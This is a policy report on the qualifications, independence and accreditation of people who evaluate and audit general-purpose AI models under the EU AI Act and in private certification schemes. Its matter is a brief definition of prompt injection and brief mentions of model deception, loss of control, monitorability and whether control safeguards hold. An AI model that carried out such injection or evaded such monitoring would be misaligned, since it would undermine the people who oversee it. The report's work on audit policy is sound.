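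The European Commission's AI Office has since published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report does not change the Code, so developers still have to apply the criteria in Appendix 3.5.

The workshop excluded the requirements for experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92. The EU could therefore end up with different standards for two people who run the same test on the same model, depending on who hired them. Some difference in the independence requirements makes sense, because an investigator needs more distance from the company than a tester the company invited. There is less reason for the required technical skills to differ.

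In another *Call for participants*, the European Commission's AI Office asked for expert input on "embedded" evaluations, in which evaluators work inside the developer's organisation. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such teams could see more than visiting evaluators do, but they would need people who understand the company's own models.

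### Experts appointed by the Commission

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office has requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before either kind of evaluation.

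Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

Any expert the Commission appoints must meet the criteria in Article 68 of the Act: scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from all AI providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides three ways to choose one:

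- The Commission can publish a call with its own selection criteria. It can use the call to set up a standing list and later appoint people from the list without another selection procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of its scientific panel on AI.
- It can hire experts through the EU's public procurement procedures.

Because each call sets its own criteria, the Commission could ask for experience with speech models or with recurrent architectures. However, a public call to evaluate one company's model might reveal an architecture that the company has kept secret. A standing list of experts and their specialities would avoid this problem.

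When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. The references to ownership and staff suggest that an "expert" can be an organisation. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Evaluators often gain experience with unreleased models by working with the developers. A firm that tested OpenAI's models in the spring could cite that work as evidence of its competence under the Code, but the same work might count against its independence if the Commission wanted to investigate OpenAI in the autumn.

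Appointed experts can receive much deeper access than external evaluators usually get. The Commission may demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the experts are testing.

The provider can object that an expert does not meet the Article 68 criteria, and the Commission may end the appointment if the provider proves this "manifestly and unequivocally". An objection that the expert evaluating a speech model has worked only with text would probably fail, because the criteria require expertise in AI, not in a particular kind of model.

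### The scientific panel

The scientific panel advises the AI Office and national authorities. It can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a possible systemic risk if a majority of its members agree. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms, and all 60 places are now filled.

In the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields:

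1. evaluating the capabilities, tendencies and impacts of general-purpose models;
2. methods of risk assessment;
3. technical measures to reduce risk, such as safety training, filters and watermarks;
4. risks from misuse and deployment, including weapons, manipulation and discrimination;
5. the use of AI in cyberattacks;
6. the cybersecurity of model developers;
7. risks that emerge from the models themselves, such as deception and loss of control;
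8. measuring the computing power used in training.

Applicants also needed a PhD or equivalent experience, professional experience, and a proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects.

The fields cover risks and methods, much like the Code's qualifications. None is specific to an architecture or to a modality such as speech, video or robot actions. Some are related to a modality, since a biologist who works on weapons risks may be able to judge protein sequences, and a specialist in detecting AI-generated content may know image forensics. Members may have other relevant skills, and the Commission publishes their biographies, but the call did not ensure that the panel would have those skills.

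The panel has nonetheless discussed a subject related to architecture. According to the European Commission, a special meeting on 9 October 2026 covered self-improving AI, incidents in which people had lost control of models, and developments affecting how well people can monitor models. How well people can monitor a model depends partly on its architecture, as the tests of looped models showed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel first met in person on 23 November.

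At least four-fifths of the panel's 60 members, or 48, must also be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The current panel has 49. Several prominent evaluation organisations are American or British, but the Commission can hire their staff through a call or procurement, for which the 2026 regulation sets no nationality quota.

Panel members serve as individuals and may not delegate their work, so the Commission would usually have to appoint several members or add an outside organisation to cover all the necessary skills. The Commission must also check whether an appointment would compromise a member's other work for the panel. If it would, another member takes over that work.

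The panel shares members with the group that wrote the Code. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald chaired working groups on the Safety and Security chapter, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair. This overlap may help the two routes develop similar standards, even though their rules are separate.

### Notified bodies acting for the Commission

Article 75(1e) concerns systems, not models. It applies only if a system meets three conditions:

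- The AI Office supervises it. Besides most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, this includes AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines, whoever made the model.
- It is high-risk.
- It needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

In practice, mainly biometric systems meet these conditions, since AI in regulated products is usually exempt and providers check most other high-risk systems themselves. A likely example is emotion-recognition software that a model developer builds on its own speech and video model. The exemptions in the Future of Life Institute's edition also cover certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

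The Commission's proposal would have let it carry out these assessments itself. Under the proposal, it "may" entrust them to notified bodies; under the final law, it "shall". The AI Office remains responsible for the assessments, but it can no longer choose to use its own staff, even if they know the underlying model better than any notified body does. The phrase "in which case", which introduces the notified body's role, is left over from the proposal and no longer quite fits, because using a notified body is now mandatory.

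The change also removes a fallback. Team-NB expects that national designation procedures can begin only after the EU and the member states adopt further rules. If no notified body has the right designation when the biometric requirements start to apply in December 2027, the Commission will have nobody to entrust with the assessment, and a developer that needs an outside assessment might have to delay its product.

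The AI Office still needs its own technical experts to recognise when a notified body performs the work inadequately, so that the Commission can withdraw the work from that body. The Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise", according to recital 29 in the Official Journal of the European Union.

### BSI's questions about the role

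BSI raised several questions about this arrangement while it was still a proposal. As a notified body, it had a commercial interest in the answers. It wanted notified bodies to have a predictable role instead of an occasional one, which the change from "may" to "shall" gave them.

BSI also asked whether a notified body would carry out a full conformity assessment, run particular tests or advise the AI Office. The final law rules out a purely advisory role, since the Commission must entrust the "performance" of the work. But it refers to "tests or assessments", so the Commission might split the work between several bodies, for example by having one examine the documentation and another test the speech model.

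The final law does not settle the legal effect of a positive assessment. BSI had asked whether it would lead to CE marking, the label showing that a product meets EU requirements, and whether it would replace the usual certificate or be a separate decision by the Commission. The answer would affect how a developer could challenge a refusal, because notified bodies must have an appeal procedure, whereas the EU courts review the Commission's decisions.

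BSI probably has less reason to be concerned about parallel assessments now. The law makes the AI Office responsible for the outside assessment that Article 43 already requires. This suggests a single procedure with a different organiser, though the law does not expressly rule out a second one.

The developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body, so the developer should no longer be able to look for the most lenient assessor. However, the law has no criteria for choosing between bodies that hold the same codes. This matters for competence because a body that has tested only chatbots can hold the code for generative and general-purpose systems. The Commission could match the assessor to the system more closely than the codes do by asking each candidate about its experience with speech, video or the particular architecture.

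### Certification or selection case by case

The EU could extend the notified-body approach to model evaluators. An authority would examine evaluators in advance, and developers would have to choose from those it approved. The case for this is strongest under the Code, where developers choose their own evaluators. Approval would set a minimum standard that did not depend on the developer's judgement. It would also help the AI Office check a developer's claim that no qualified evaluator was available, and could save part of the four weeks that a public call takes.

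A notified body checks a system against legal requirements, whereas an evaluator of a model with systemic risk often has to estimate a danger for which no agreed test exists. Developers who follow the Code also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A certificate could show that an evaluator used sound methods in the past, but it could not establish in advance which method would suit a new risk or what result would make a release unacceptable.

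The number of specialities is another problem. Separate certificates for the Code's four main risks, six modalities and five families of architecture would give

4 × 6 × 5 = 120

combinations, many of which might have no applicant. Certifying by risk alone would be manageable but would leave out the skills that the speech, robot and diffusion experiments showed to be important. A small research group that had just invented the best test for a new architecture might also lack the permanent staff and formal procedures that notified bodies need.

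Selecting evaluators case by case avoids these problems, because the person choosing can consider the risk, modality and architecture together. A voice model that might help someone grow a pathogen, for example, might need a virologist, a speech engineer and an experienced red-teamer. But the person choosing needs relevant information and an incentive to choose well. The developer knows the architecture but may prefer an undemanding evaluator. The Commission has less reason to prefer one, but it may first have to ask how the model works.

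A public register would probably be a better next step than mandatory certification. The AI Office could record which risks, modalities and architectures each evaluator has worked on, with evidence such as past reports or results on models with planted flaws. The register could build on the standing list that the Commission may set up for Article 92. Developers could still hire an unlisted evaluator if they explained why, which would partly answer the objection that fixed criteria exclude unusual assessors.

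The register would be more useful if evaluators also disclosed the judgements behind their results. Martino Lena argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices that would not dictate how to make them. If external evaluators used it too, the AI Office could see, for example, that one had stopped after testing a voice model only in text, and could consider this before relying on that evaluator again.

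## Certificates and accreditation for auditors outside the notified-body system

A register of model evaluators would need evidence of what each evaluator can do. Private certificates, which several organisations now offer to AI auditors and testers, could provide some of it. In the EU, nobody needs a certificate to evaluate a general-purpose model, but a developer looking for an evaluator might ask for one, as might a company buying an AI product.

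A personal certificate shows that an individual has passed an exam or met other conditions. Accreditation shows that an accreditation body has found an organisation competent for a stated activity. None of the schemes in the table is a licence, which is legal permission to do something otherwise forbidden. In the United States, for example, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company unless it has registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), however many qualified accountants it employs.

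| Scheme | Who gets the approval | Evidence of practical skill | Architecture or modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Firms that certify AI management systems | Supervised audits of management systems | The audit team must know the client's technical area, such as computer vision |
| PECB and TRECCERT lead-auditor certificates | Individuals | Proof of experience, as well as an exam | One certificate for all technologies |
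| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | Individuals | An existing audit qualification, as well as an exam | One certificate for all technologies |
| AIUC-1 | Firms that audit AI agents | A witnessed audit | Requirements for agents differ by capability, such as voice |
| CREST's Security Testing of AI | Firms that test the security of AI systems | Assessment of staff, methods and evidence | "Technology-agnostic" |

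Researchers have written little about who should carry out AI audits. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about AI audits that examine how a system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings. More than half specified no auditor role, and fewer than 5% (at most two documents) cited an established standard or certification. Even documents that used the word "auditor" usually did not say what qualifications an auditor needs. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in the industry's quality-management standard. Davis and colleagues ended their searches in November 2024 and excluded ISO standards, so their figures mostly describe the literature from before the schemes covered in this section existed.

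### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, is a standard for the management systems that organisations use to govern their AI. A company can obtain a certificate without developing a general-purpose model. For example, BSI has certified KPMG Australia, a professional services firm.

Suppose a developer has a rule that staff must test every new speech model for harmful answers before release. An auditor of the management system checks that the rule exists, that someone is responsible for it and that the records include a test for each release. If the staff tested only adult voices, the model could still give a child dangerous instructions even though the records were complete. A good auditor might ask about this but would not have to run a test. Sensiba, an audit firm that works with both kinds of standard, says that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether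 a particular agent's safeguards work.

ISO (2025) sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates in ISO/IEC 42006. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the holder to label its products, which should stop companies from presenting it as proof that a model is safe. The standard also sets minimum conditions for each auditor:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level;
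- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work on AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, in the past five years, with supervision from a more experienced auditor.

These conditions are easier for an auditor to meet than for an AI specialist. An information-security auditor who spent a year helping to introduce a chatbot could qualify without ever having tested a model. A researcher who has spent eight years finding faults in speech models would first need experience auditing management systems. In the meantime, a certification firm could use the researcher as a technical expert.

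Modality matters when the firm puts together a team. The firm must define the knowledge and skills that the team needs for the client's "technical area". A note in the standard gives computer vision, natural language processing and data mining as examples, but does not mention architectures. No auditor has to know every area. The firm decides how much knowledge is enough, so for a client with a speech model, one firm might require a speech engineer and another might require a short course.

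A future team leader normally trains under someone who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three information-security management audits can count instead, so some of the first team leaders may train under people who have rarely audited AI management.

National accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess certification firms. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses a checklist called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The applicant fills in one column and the assessors complete the rest. Like a notified body's application, such documents provide little evidence of how well the firm's auditors understand a technology such as computer vision.

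Accreditation bodies also watch firms carry out audits. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, to the audit firm Schellman. According to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, the two disagreed on an issue involving the transparency of proprietary algorithms, which came up when ANAB watched a real audit. ANAB eventually accepted Schellman's position, but this left open how an audit could account for bias and hallucinations without revealing trade secrets.

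Individuals can obtain certificates for the same kind of work. To earn PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* certificate, a candidate must pass an exam and show five years of work experience, including two in AI management systems, and 300 hours of auditing such systems. Several national accreditation bodies have accredited PECB under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organisations that certify people. TRECCERT's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* certificate also requires an exam and proof of experience, and is valid for three years.

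ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certificate to people who already hold an audit qualification, such as its own CISA or a public accountant's. Candidates take an exam. Holders renew the certificate every three years through continuing education, without another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in a US government database of occupations.

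A client can reasonably treat these certificates as evidence that someone knows how to plan an audit and assess an organisation's controls. However, none of the conditions above requires a candidate to find a fault in a working model, and none distinguishes between auditing speech models and auditing text models.

### AIUC-1 and auditors of agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 to certify AI agents. It covers a particular agent rather than a company's management of AI, and combines an audit of documents and controls with thousands of adversarial tests. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year.

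AIUC accredits the audit firms itself. Schellman became the first accredited firm in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026), and Coalfire announced provisional accreditation in May (Coalfire, 2026). Sensiba, also provisionally accredited, explains that a firm receives full accreditation after it completes a witnessed audit to AIUC's standards. A firm can therefore call itself provisionally accredited before it completes the audit meant to prove its skill.

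The witnessed audit also covers only part of the work. Schellman says AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence and writes the report. According to Sensiba, the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. Reviewing these takes useful technical skills, but a firm could presumably pass the witnessed audit without showing that it can get an agent to misbehave.

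Modality affects what AIUC-1 requires of an agent. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, explains that a voice agent must meet voice-specific requirements. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice company that helps develop those requirements and whose agents went through 5,835 tests to obtain the certificate. ElevenLabs probably knows more about synthetic speech than most auditors do, but it has an interest in requirements that its products can meet.

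The auditors' accreditation does not seem to follow the same division. Neither Coalfire nor Sensiba mentions a separate approval for voice agents, so a firm that completed its witnessed audit on a text agent could apparently audit a voice agent too.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, sees a conflict of interest in AIUC's roles. The company writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available, and no outside accreditation body checks its work. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor seeking certification also chooses the auditor and which agent to certify.

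AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. This is a fair point about harms that lead to claims, but it is less convincing for a voice agent that often misunderstands people with a particular accent, since most of those people would never make a claim.

### CREST and security testers

CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, opened an accreditation in August 2026 for firms that test the security of systems based on generative AI. *Testing the testers*, published by Compare the Cloud, points out that conventional testers may never have encountered attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

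Applicants must hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's computers) or apply for it at the same time. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods and tools, and the evidence for its conclusions. The tests must cover the whole system, including its data sources, memory and tools. This makes sense for security because an attacker may be able to steal data through a badly protected tool even if the model behaves well.

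CREST calls the requirements "technology-agnostic", so they may stay useful when designs change, but a firm with experience only of text assistants could hold the same accreditation as a specialist in voice agents. Tarre does not mention a test in which the firm has to find a known weakness. CREST already sets hands-on exams for individual penetration testers, so it would have relevant experience if it wanted to add such a test.

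Buyers could easily confuse this accreditation with one that CREST introduced a month earlier for firms that use AI in ordinary penetration tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive that earlier accreditation. Those firms have shown that they can use AI responsibly in their work, but this isn't evidence that they can test AI systems.

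### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete system for auditors of the most capable models and their developers. These auditors would examine a company's security, internal use of AI and safety decisions as well as its models.

Under the proposal, individuals would first earn a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could add endorsements in specialities such as:

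- capability evaluation;
- alignment, or whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend;
- control, or whether safeguards would hold if it did not;
- information security;
- cybersecurity;
- biosecurity.

Brundage and colleagues call for several tiers of certificate, but describe only the first.

An organisation could earn accreditation based on its certified staff and quality management. Governments might require accreditation for some purposes, such as public procurement, where it would work much like a licence. People without certificates could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis. The proposal also includes extra training for academics, from graduate students to professors, many of whom already have the technical skills. Where several organisations share an audit, a lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit.

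Each audit would have one of four assurance levels. The first corresponds to the best current practice. At higher levels, auditors would rely less on what the company tells them, and at the fourth they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. The recommendation on accreditation does not link the certificates to these levels. Linking them would be sensible, because checking a company's claims takes more skill than accepting them.

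A non-profit overseer modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would supervise the auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than the civil service and compete for technical experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls it. They also want the board to have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries.

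The PCAOB's inspection results show why an overseer has to inspect audits as well as approve firms. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, PCAOB staff found that the firm, though registered, had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. A poorly supported opinion can still be correct, and the rate among all audits is probably lower because inspectors select many audits that look risky.

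Until a law creates such a body, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audits and auditors. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which evaluate or certify AI and could gain work if audits became more common. This potential conflict of interest is a good reason for the overseer's board to include outsiders.

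### Endorsements for architecture and modality

None of the suggested endorsements concerns an architecture or a modality, but the same structure could include them. Similarly, in business aviation, auditors already qualified under IS-BAO, a standard for operators of business aircraft, must take an extra course to be accredited to audit drone operators. IBAC, the industry council responsible for the standard, describes a course that covers small drones flying within the pilot's sight, with further courses in development. This course is online, but an endorsement in speech or robotics should also involve practical work.

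Endorsements would be much easier to manage than a separate certificate for every type of audit. With the six specialities above, six modalities and five families of architecture, examiners would need

6 + 6 + 5 = 17

endorsements, compared with 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 certificates for all the combinations. Team members could hold different endorsements. To find out whether a looped voice model would help someone make a biological weapon, a lead auditor could bring together a biosecurity specialist, a speech engineer and someone who can probe activations separately for each pass.

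The disadvantage of having fewer tests is that nobody would have tested the combination. The biologist might write excellent questions without knowing that spoken questions draw more information from the model than written ones, while the speech engineer might know this but fail to recognise a dangerous answer. The lead auditor's exam could therefore include a practical exercise with specialists from different fields.

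Modality endorsements should probably come first, for the same reasons that favour modality over architecture in the EU's technology codes. For architecture, a short module that expires after a year or two might be enough.

### Plans in the United Kingdom and American states

The British government has started with individual professionals rather than firms. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which set out plans to professionalise AI assurance (the British term for work that includes auditing and testing). The department planned to convene a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills and competencies framework. These could later support professional certification or registration. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

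Starting with individual auditors rather than firms is reasonable, because an accreditation body needs an agreed standard to assess a firm against, and many kinds of AI testing do not have one yet. A skills framework would also be a good place to distinguish expertise in speech, images or robotics from general audit skills.

California added qualification rules for cybersecurity auditors to its privacy regulations in 2025. Certain businesses must use a qualified, objective and independent auditor who knows cybersecurity and how to audit a cybersecurity programme. The auditor must also follow procedures that the profession accepts, such as those of ISACA or ISO. Because those procedures already existed, California could write the rule without creating its own exam.

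California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, also dates from 2025. It requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but sets no qualifications for them. If the state later wanted to copy the cybersecurity rule for AI, it would first need an equivalent set of accepted procedures for testing models.

### What exams, witnessed audits and blind tests can reveal

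A written exam tests knowledge cheaply and gives every candidate the same questions. It can test whether candidates know why a diffusion language model lacks exact next-token probabilities, or why 300 clean test runs cannot rule out a rare failure, but not whether they would notice either problem under pressure in a real audit. A practical exam is a better test of that, although candidates know that there is something to find.

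In a witnessed audit, the observer can see whether the auditor asks for the right records, checks that the tested model is the released one, and draws a conclusion that the evidence supports. An observer with expertise in speech can also notice, for example, that all the test voices belong to adults. But the auditor will probably take more care than usual while being watched, and nobody knows how many faults the audit missed.

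A second team could repeat the audit with the same access, which is one of the inspection methods that Brundage and colleagues suggest. They also propose measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Simple agreement can be misleading when most conclusions are favourable. If two auditors each accept 90 of a developer's 100 safety claims and agree on 90 of the 100, the result looks good. But two people who accepted claims at random at that rate would agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A common statistic called kappa corrects for this:

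κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the two auditors agreed on rejecting only five claims, and each rejected five others that the other accepted. Even a high kappa would not prove that the auditors were right, because two teams that have worked only with text could miss the same problem with accents.

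Blind tests measure what auditors find when they think the job is real. Forensic laboratories such as the Houston Forensic Science Center already use them, mixing made-up cases into ordinary work. Hundl and colleagues (2020) reported that the Center's analysts recognised only 51 of 901 completed blind samples as tests. An overseer of AI auditors could ask cooperating companies to pose as ordinary clients and submit agents, some with a planted fault and some without.

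A few blind tests would not justify revoking an auditor's accreditation. An auditor who finds 90% of planted faults has a 73% chance of finding three out of three (0.9³), so a rule that requires finding all three would fail 27% of such auditors. One who finds only half would still pass 12.5% of the time. The overseer could combine results over several years, or use a failure as a reason to inspect the firm's other audits. As in the planted-flaw experiments, success with artificial faults may also be a poor predictor of success with natural ones.

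Blind tests would be easiest for agents, because many companies build them. Only a few companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models, so an auditor would quickly recognise a fictitious one. With the overseer's agreement, a developer could instead give the auditor a secretly altered version of its real model and supply the true version after the test. The audit would take longer, and the developer would have to make sure nobody released the altered version by mistake.

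### Whether credentials come too early

Credentials could lock in weak methods. Someone who passed an exam in 2025 could hold a three-year certificate until 2028 without being tested on the 2026 experiments on looped models. AIUC can update its standard every quarter, but adding requirements for agents does not by itself give auditors new skills. Brundage and colleagues note that standards can take years to update while AI changes within months, and they recommend standards that fix the goals but let auditors choose their own metrics and tests.

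Formal schemes can also favour large firms. Sensiba's list of AIUC-1 auditors includes two large accounting networks, BDO and Grant Thornton. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certification firm to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could be expensive for a small firm with one very large client. The standard also prohibits outsourcing, so a large firm may hire an individual speech expert but cannot pass part of a certification audit to a specialist laboratory.

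However, large firms also have an advantage when auditors have no credentials, because clients who cannot judge an auditor's skill often choose a well-known name. An affordable test could help a ten-person laboratory prove that it finds more faults in speech models than a famous competitor. The proposal would also let new specialists work in limited roles while they qualify for certificates.

Both objections depend on the type of test. A test of whether an auditor finds the fault leaves the method open, so a small laboratory with a new technique can pass it. A requirement for ten days of management-system audits doesn't leave the method open, and such a laboratory may be unable to meet it. Certification bodies could offer practical tests in speech or robotics now, as optional additions to their existing certificates, and make them compulsory only if the results predict how well auditors do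 in blind tests.

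## Why qualified auditors are hard to find

Practical tests could identify skilled auditors, but they wouldn't create any. Complaints about a shortage of auditors also mix up four separate problems:

- too few organisations hold an official designation;
- too few people know how to evaluate models;
- many of the people who do know how are not independent of the developers;
- some independent experts lack the access, security clearance or insurance that an audit requires.

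Training more speech specialists does little to help a laboratory in a country with no notifying authority, and paying evaluators more doesn't give them access to a model's weights.

### Designated bodies and notifying authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national plans, reports that 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law a week before the deadline. It attributes the delays to disputes between agencies over their powers, slow legislative procedures and domestic politics, such as Germany's early election.

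By 17 June 2026, nine states had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on the market. The Future of Life Institute classed another 12 as partly clear because they had a draft law, had made an announcement or had named only one authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). That probably made Germany the tenth state to name both, because the draft gave both roles to the Federal Network Agency.

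The count is uncertain even for countries that seemed to have finished. Denmark is one of the nine, under a law in force since August 2025. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (August 2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., says the country had still not named a national supervisor. This may be because the 2025 law did not cover the transparency rules that had just begun to apply.

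An authority that formally exists may also be unready to process applications. It needs a procedure and staff who can judge an applicant's AI expertise, and no public figure shows how many authorities had both in late 2026. Some countries have made this harder by dividing the role among several authorities. Finland has four notifying authorities and Slovenia five, and a Dutch draft proposes ten. This division lets officials who already know a sector assess the bodies in it. But if each of the ten Dutch authorities hired two AI specialists, the country would need 20 before anyone had assessed a product, and the authorities would be recruiting them from the same pool as the bodies they approve.

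The number of notified bodies is even less clear. *Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish a list of them and keep it up to date. The total for late 2026 is probably very small, because Team-NB, the association of medical-device bodies, expected that national designation procedures might begin only in early 2027.

### Team-NB's warnings

Team-NB has warned about capacity since at least April 2025. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it called the timelines tight and welcomed plans for member states to coordinate how they designate and oversee bodies. The VPH Institute's summary, *Team-NB published a position paper on European Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, adds that the separate AI designation could become a bottleneck because medical-device bodies were already few and overstretched.

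In October 2025, Team-NB told the Commission that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the Act. Its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025) also explains how a shortage can arise without any body closing. Manufacturers who are unsure of the rules submit incomplete files, which need extra rounds of review, so the same specialists finish fewer assessments. By spring 2026, Team-NB also expected late standards to make each assessment more complex, and predicted a "failed implementation" for medical devices if policy did not change.

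The association wanted the EU to guarantee that bodies could recover their full costs, including those from repeated tests and late documents. It also questioned whether the qualification requirements needed to be so detailed, since keeping specialists qualified is expensive.

Its members would gain from both changes, and from a quick route that favours existing bodies over new competitors. The point about cost is still serious for narrow technology codes. Suppose a speech engineer costs a body €120,000 a year. That adds €3,000 to each voice assessment if the body does 40 a year, but €30,000 if it does four, in which case it might reasonably decide not to offer them.

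### What happened with medical devices

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in April 2017, required every existing notified body to apply for a new designation. Bodies could apply from 26 November 2017, and BSI's British company received the first designation about 14 months later, in January 2019. The number of bodies had fallen to about 20 when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, and it did not return to around 50 until about 2025.

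The backlog of certificates was worse. Commission figures from late 2022 put the number of certificates under the old rules at 22,793, of which 17,095 were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, which left roughly 6,100 applications unfinished. The bodies estimated that they would reach about 7,000 certificates by May 2024, less than a third of the number they had to replace. (The comparison is rough, since some manufacturers had stopped selling the products and one new certificate can replace several old ones.)

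In 2020, the EU delayed the start of the regulation by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023, it postponed the May 2024 deadline for many older devices by more than three years.

If the procedure opens in January 2027 and the first AI designation also takes 14 months, that designation will come in March 2028. That is three months after the requirements for biometric systems begin to apply and five months before those for regulated products. AI designations could be quicker, because the medical procedure involved experts from several countries. They could also be slower, because the medical bodies were reapplying for work they had done for years, whereas many AI applicants will have to show they can do work that is new to them.

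The surge in demand should be smaller for AI. Unchanged systems already on the market generally need no certificate, so AI has no equivalent of 17,095 certificates expiring within five months. But developers update AI systems more often than manufacturers redesign hip implants, and each significant change could require an assessment.

### People with the skills

No census of model evaluators exists, and there is no agreed definition of one, but staff numbers at the main evaluation organisations give some idea of the scale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the AI Office's safety unit, which is probably the same team. The UK's AI Security Institute had more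 than 100 technical staff in 2025, while METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known independent evaluators, had at most a few dozen employees each.

AI companies pay much more than governments do. In 2025, the British institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs at about $315,000 to $560,000, excluding any shares. The top British salary was worth around $190,000, well below the bottom of Anthropic's range. In 2024, the Commission hired some of the AI Office's first technology specialists on contracts with basic salaries starting at roughly €4,000 a month, although EU staff also receive allowances and pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax. METR's salaries are closer to those of the companies, but as a non-profit it cannot offer shares.

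Some people accept less money to do public work, so the pay gap doesn't make recruitment impossible. It probably matters most for experienced engineers, who could lead an audit but whom AI companies also want to hire.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine high-risk audit regimes to gauge how many people AI audits would need. Eight of the regimes were American, and the ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms. Public agencies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when possible harm was severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, checks were expensive and a few companies dominated the market. Advanced AI could meet all these conditions. The table gives staffing estimates for seven of the regimes.

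| Audit regime | Audit staff at the public body | Staff if the industry were the size of US advanced AI in 2024 | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
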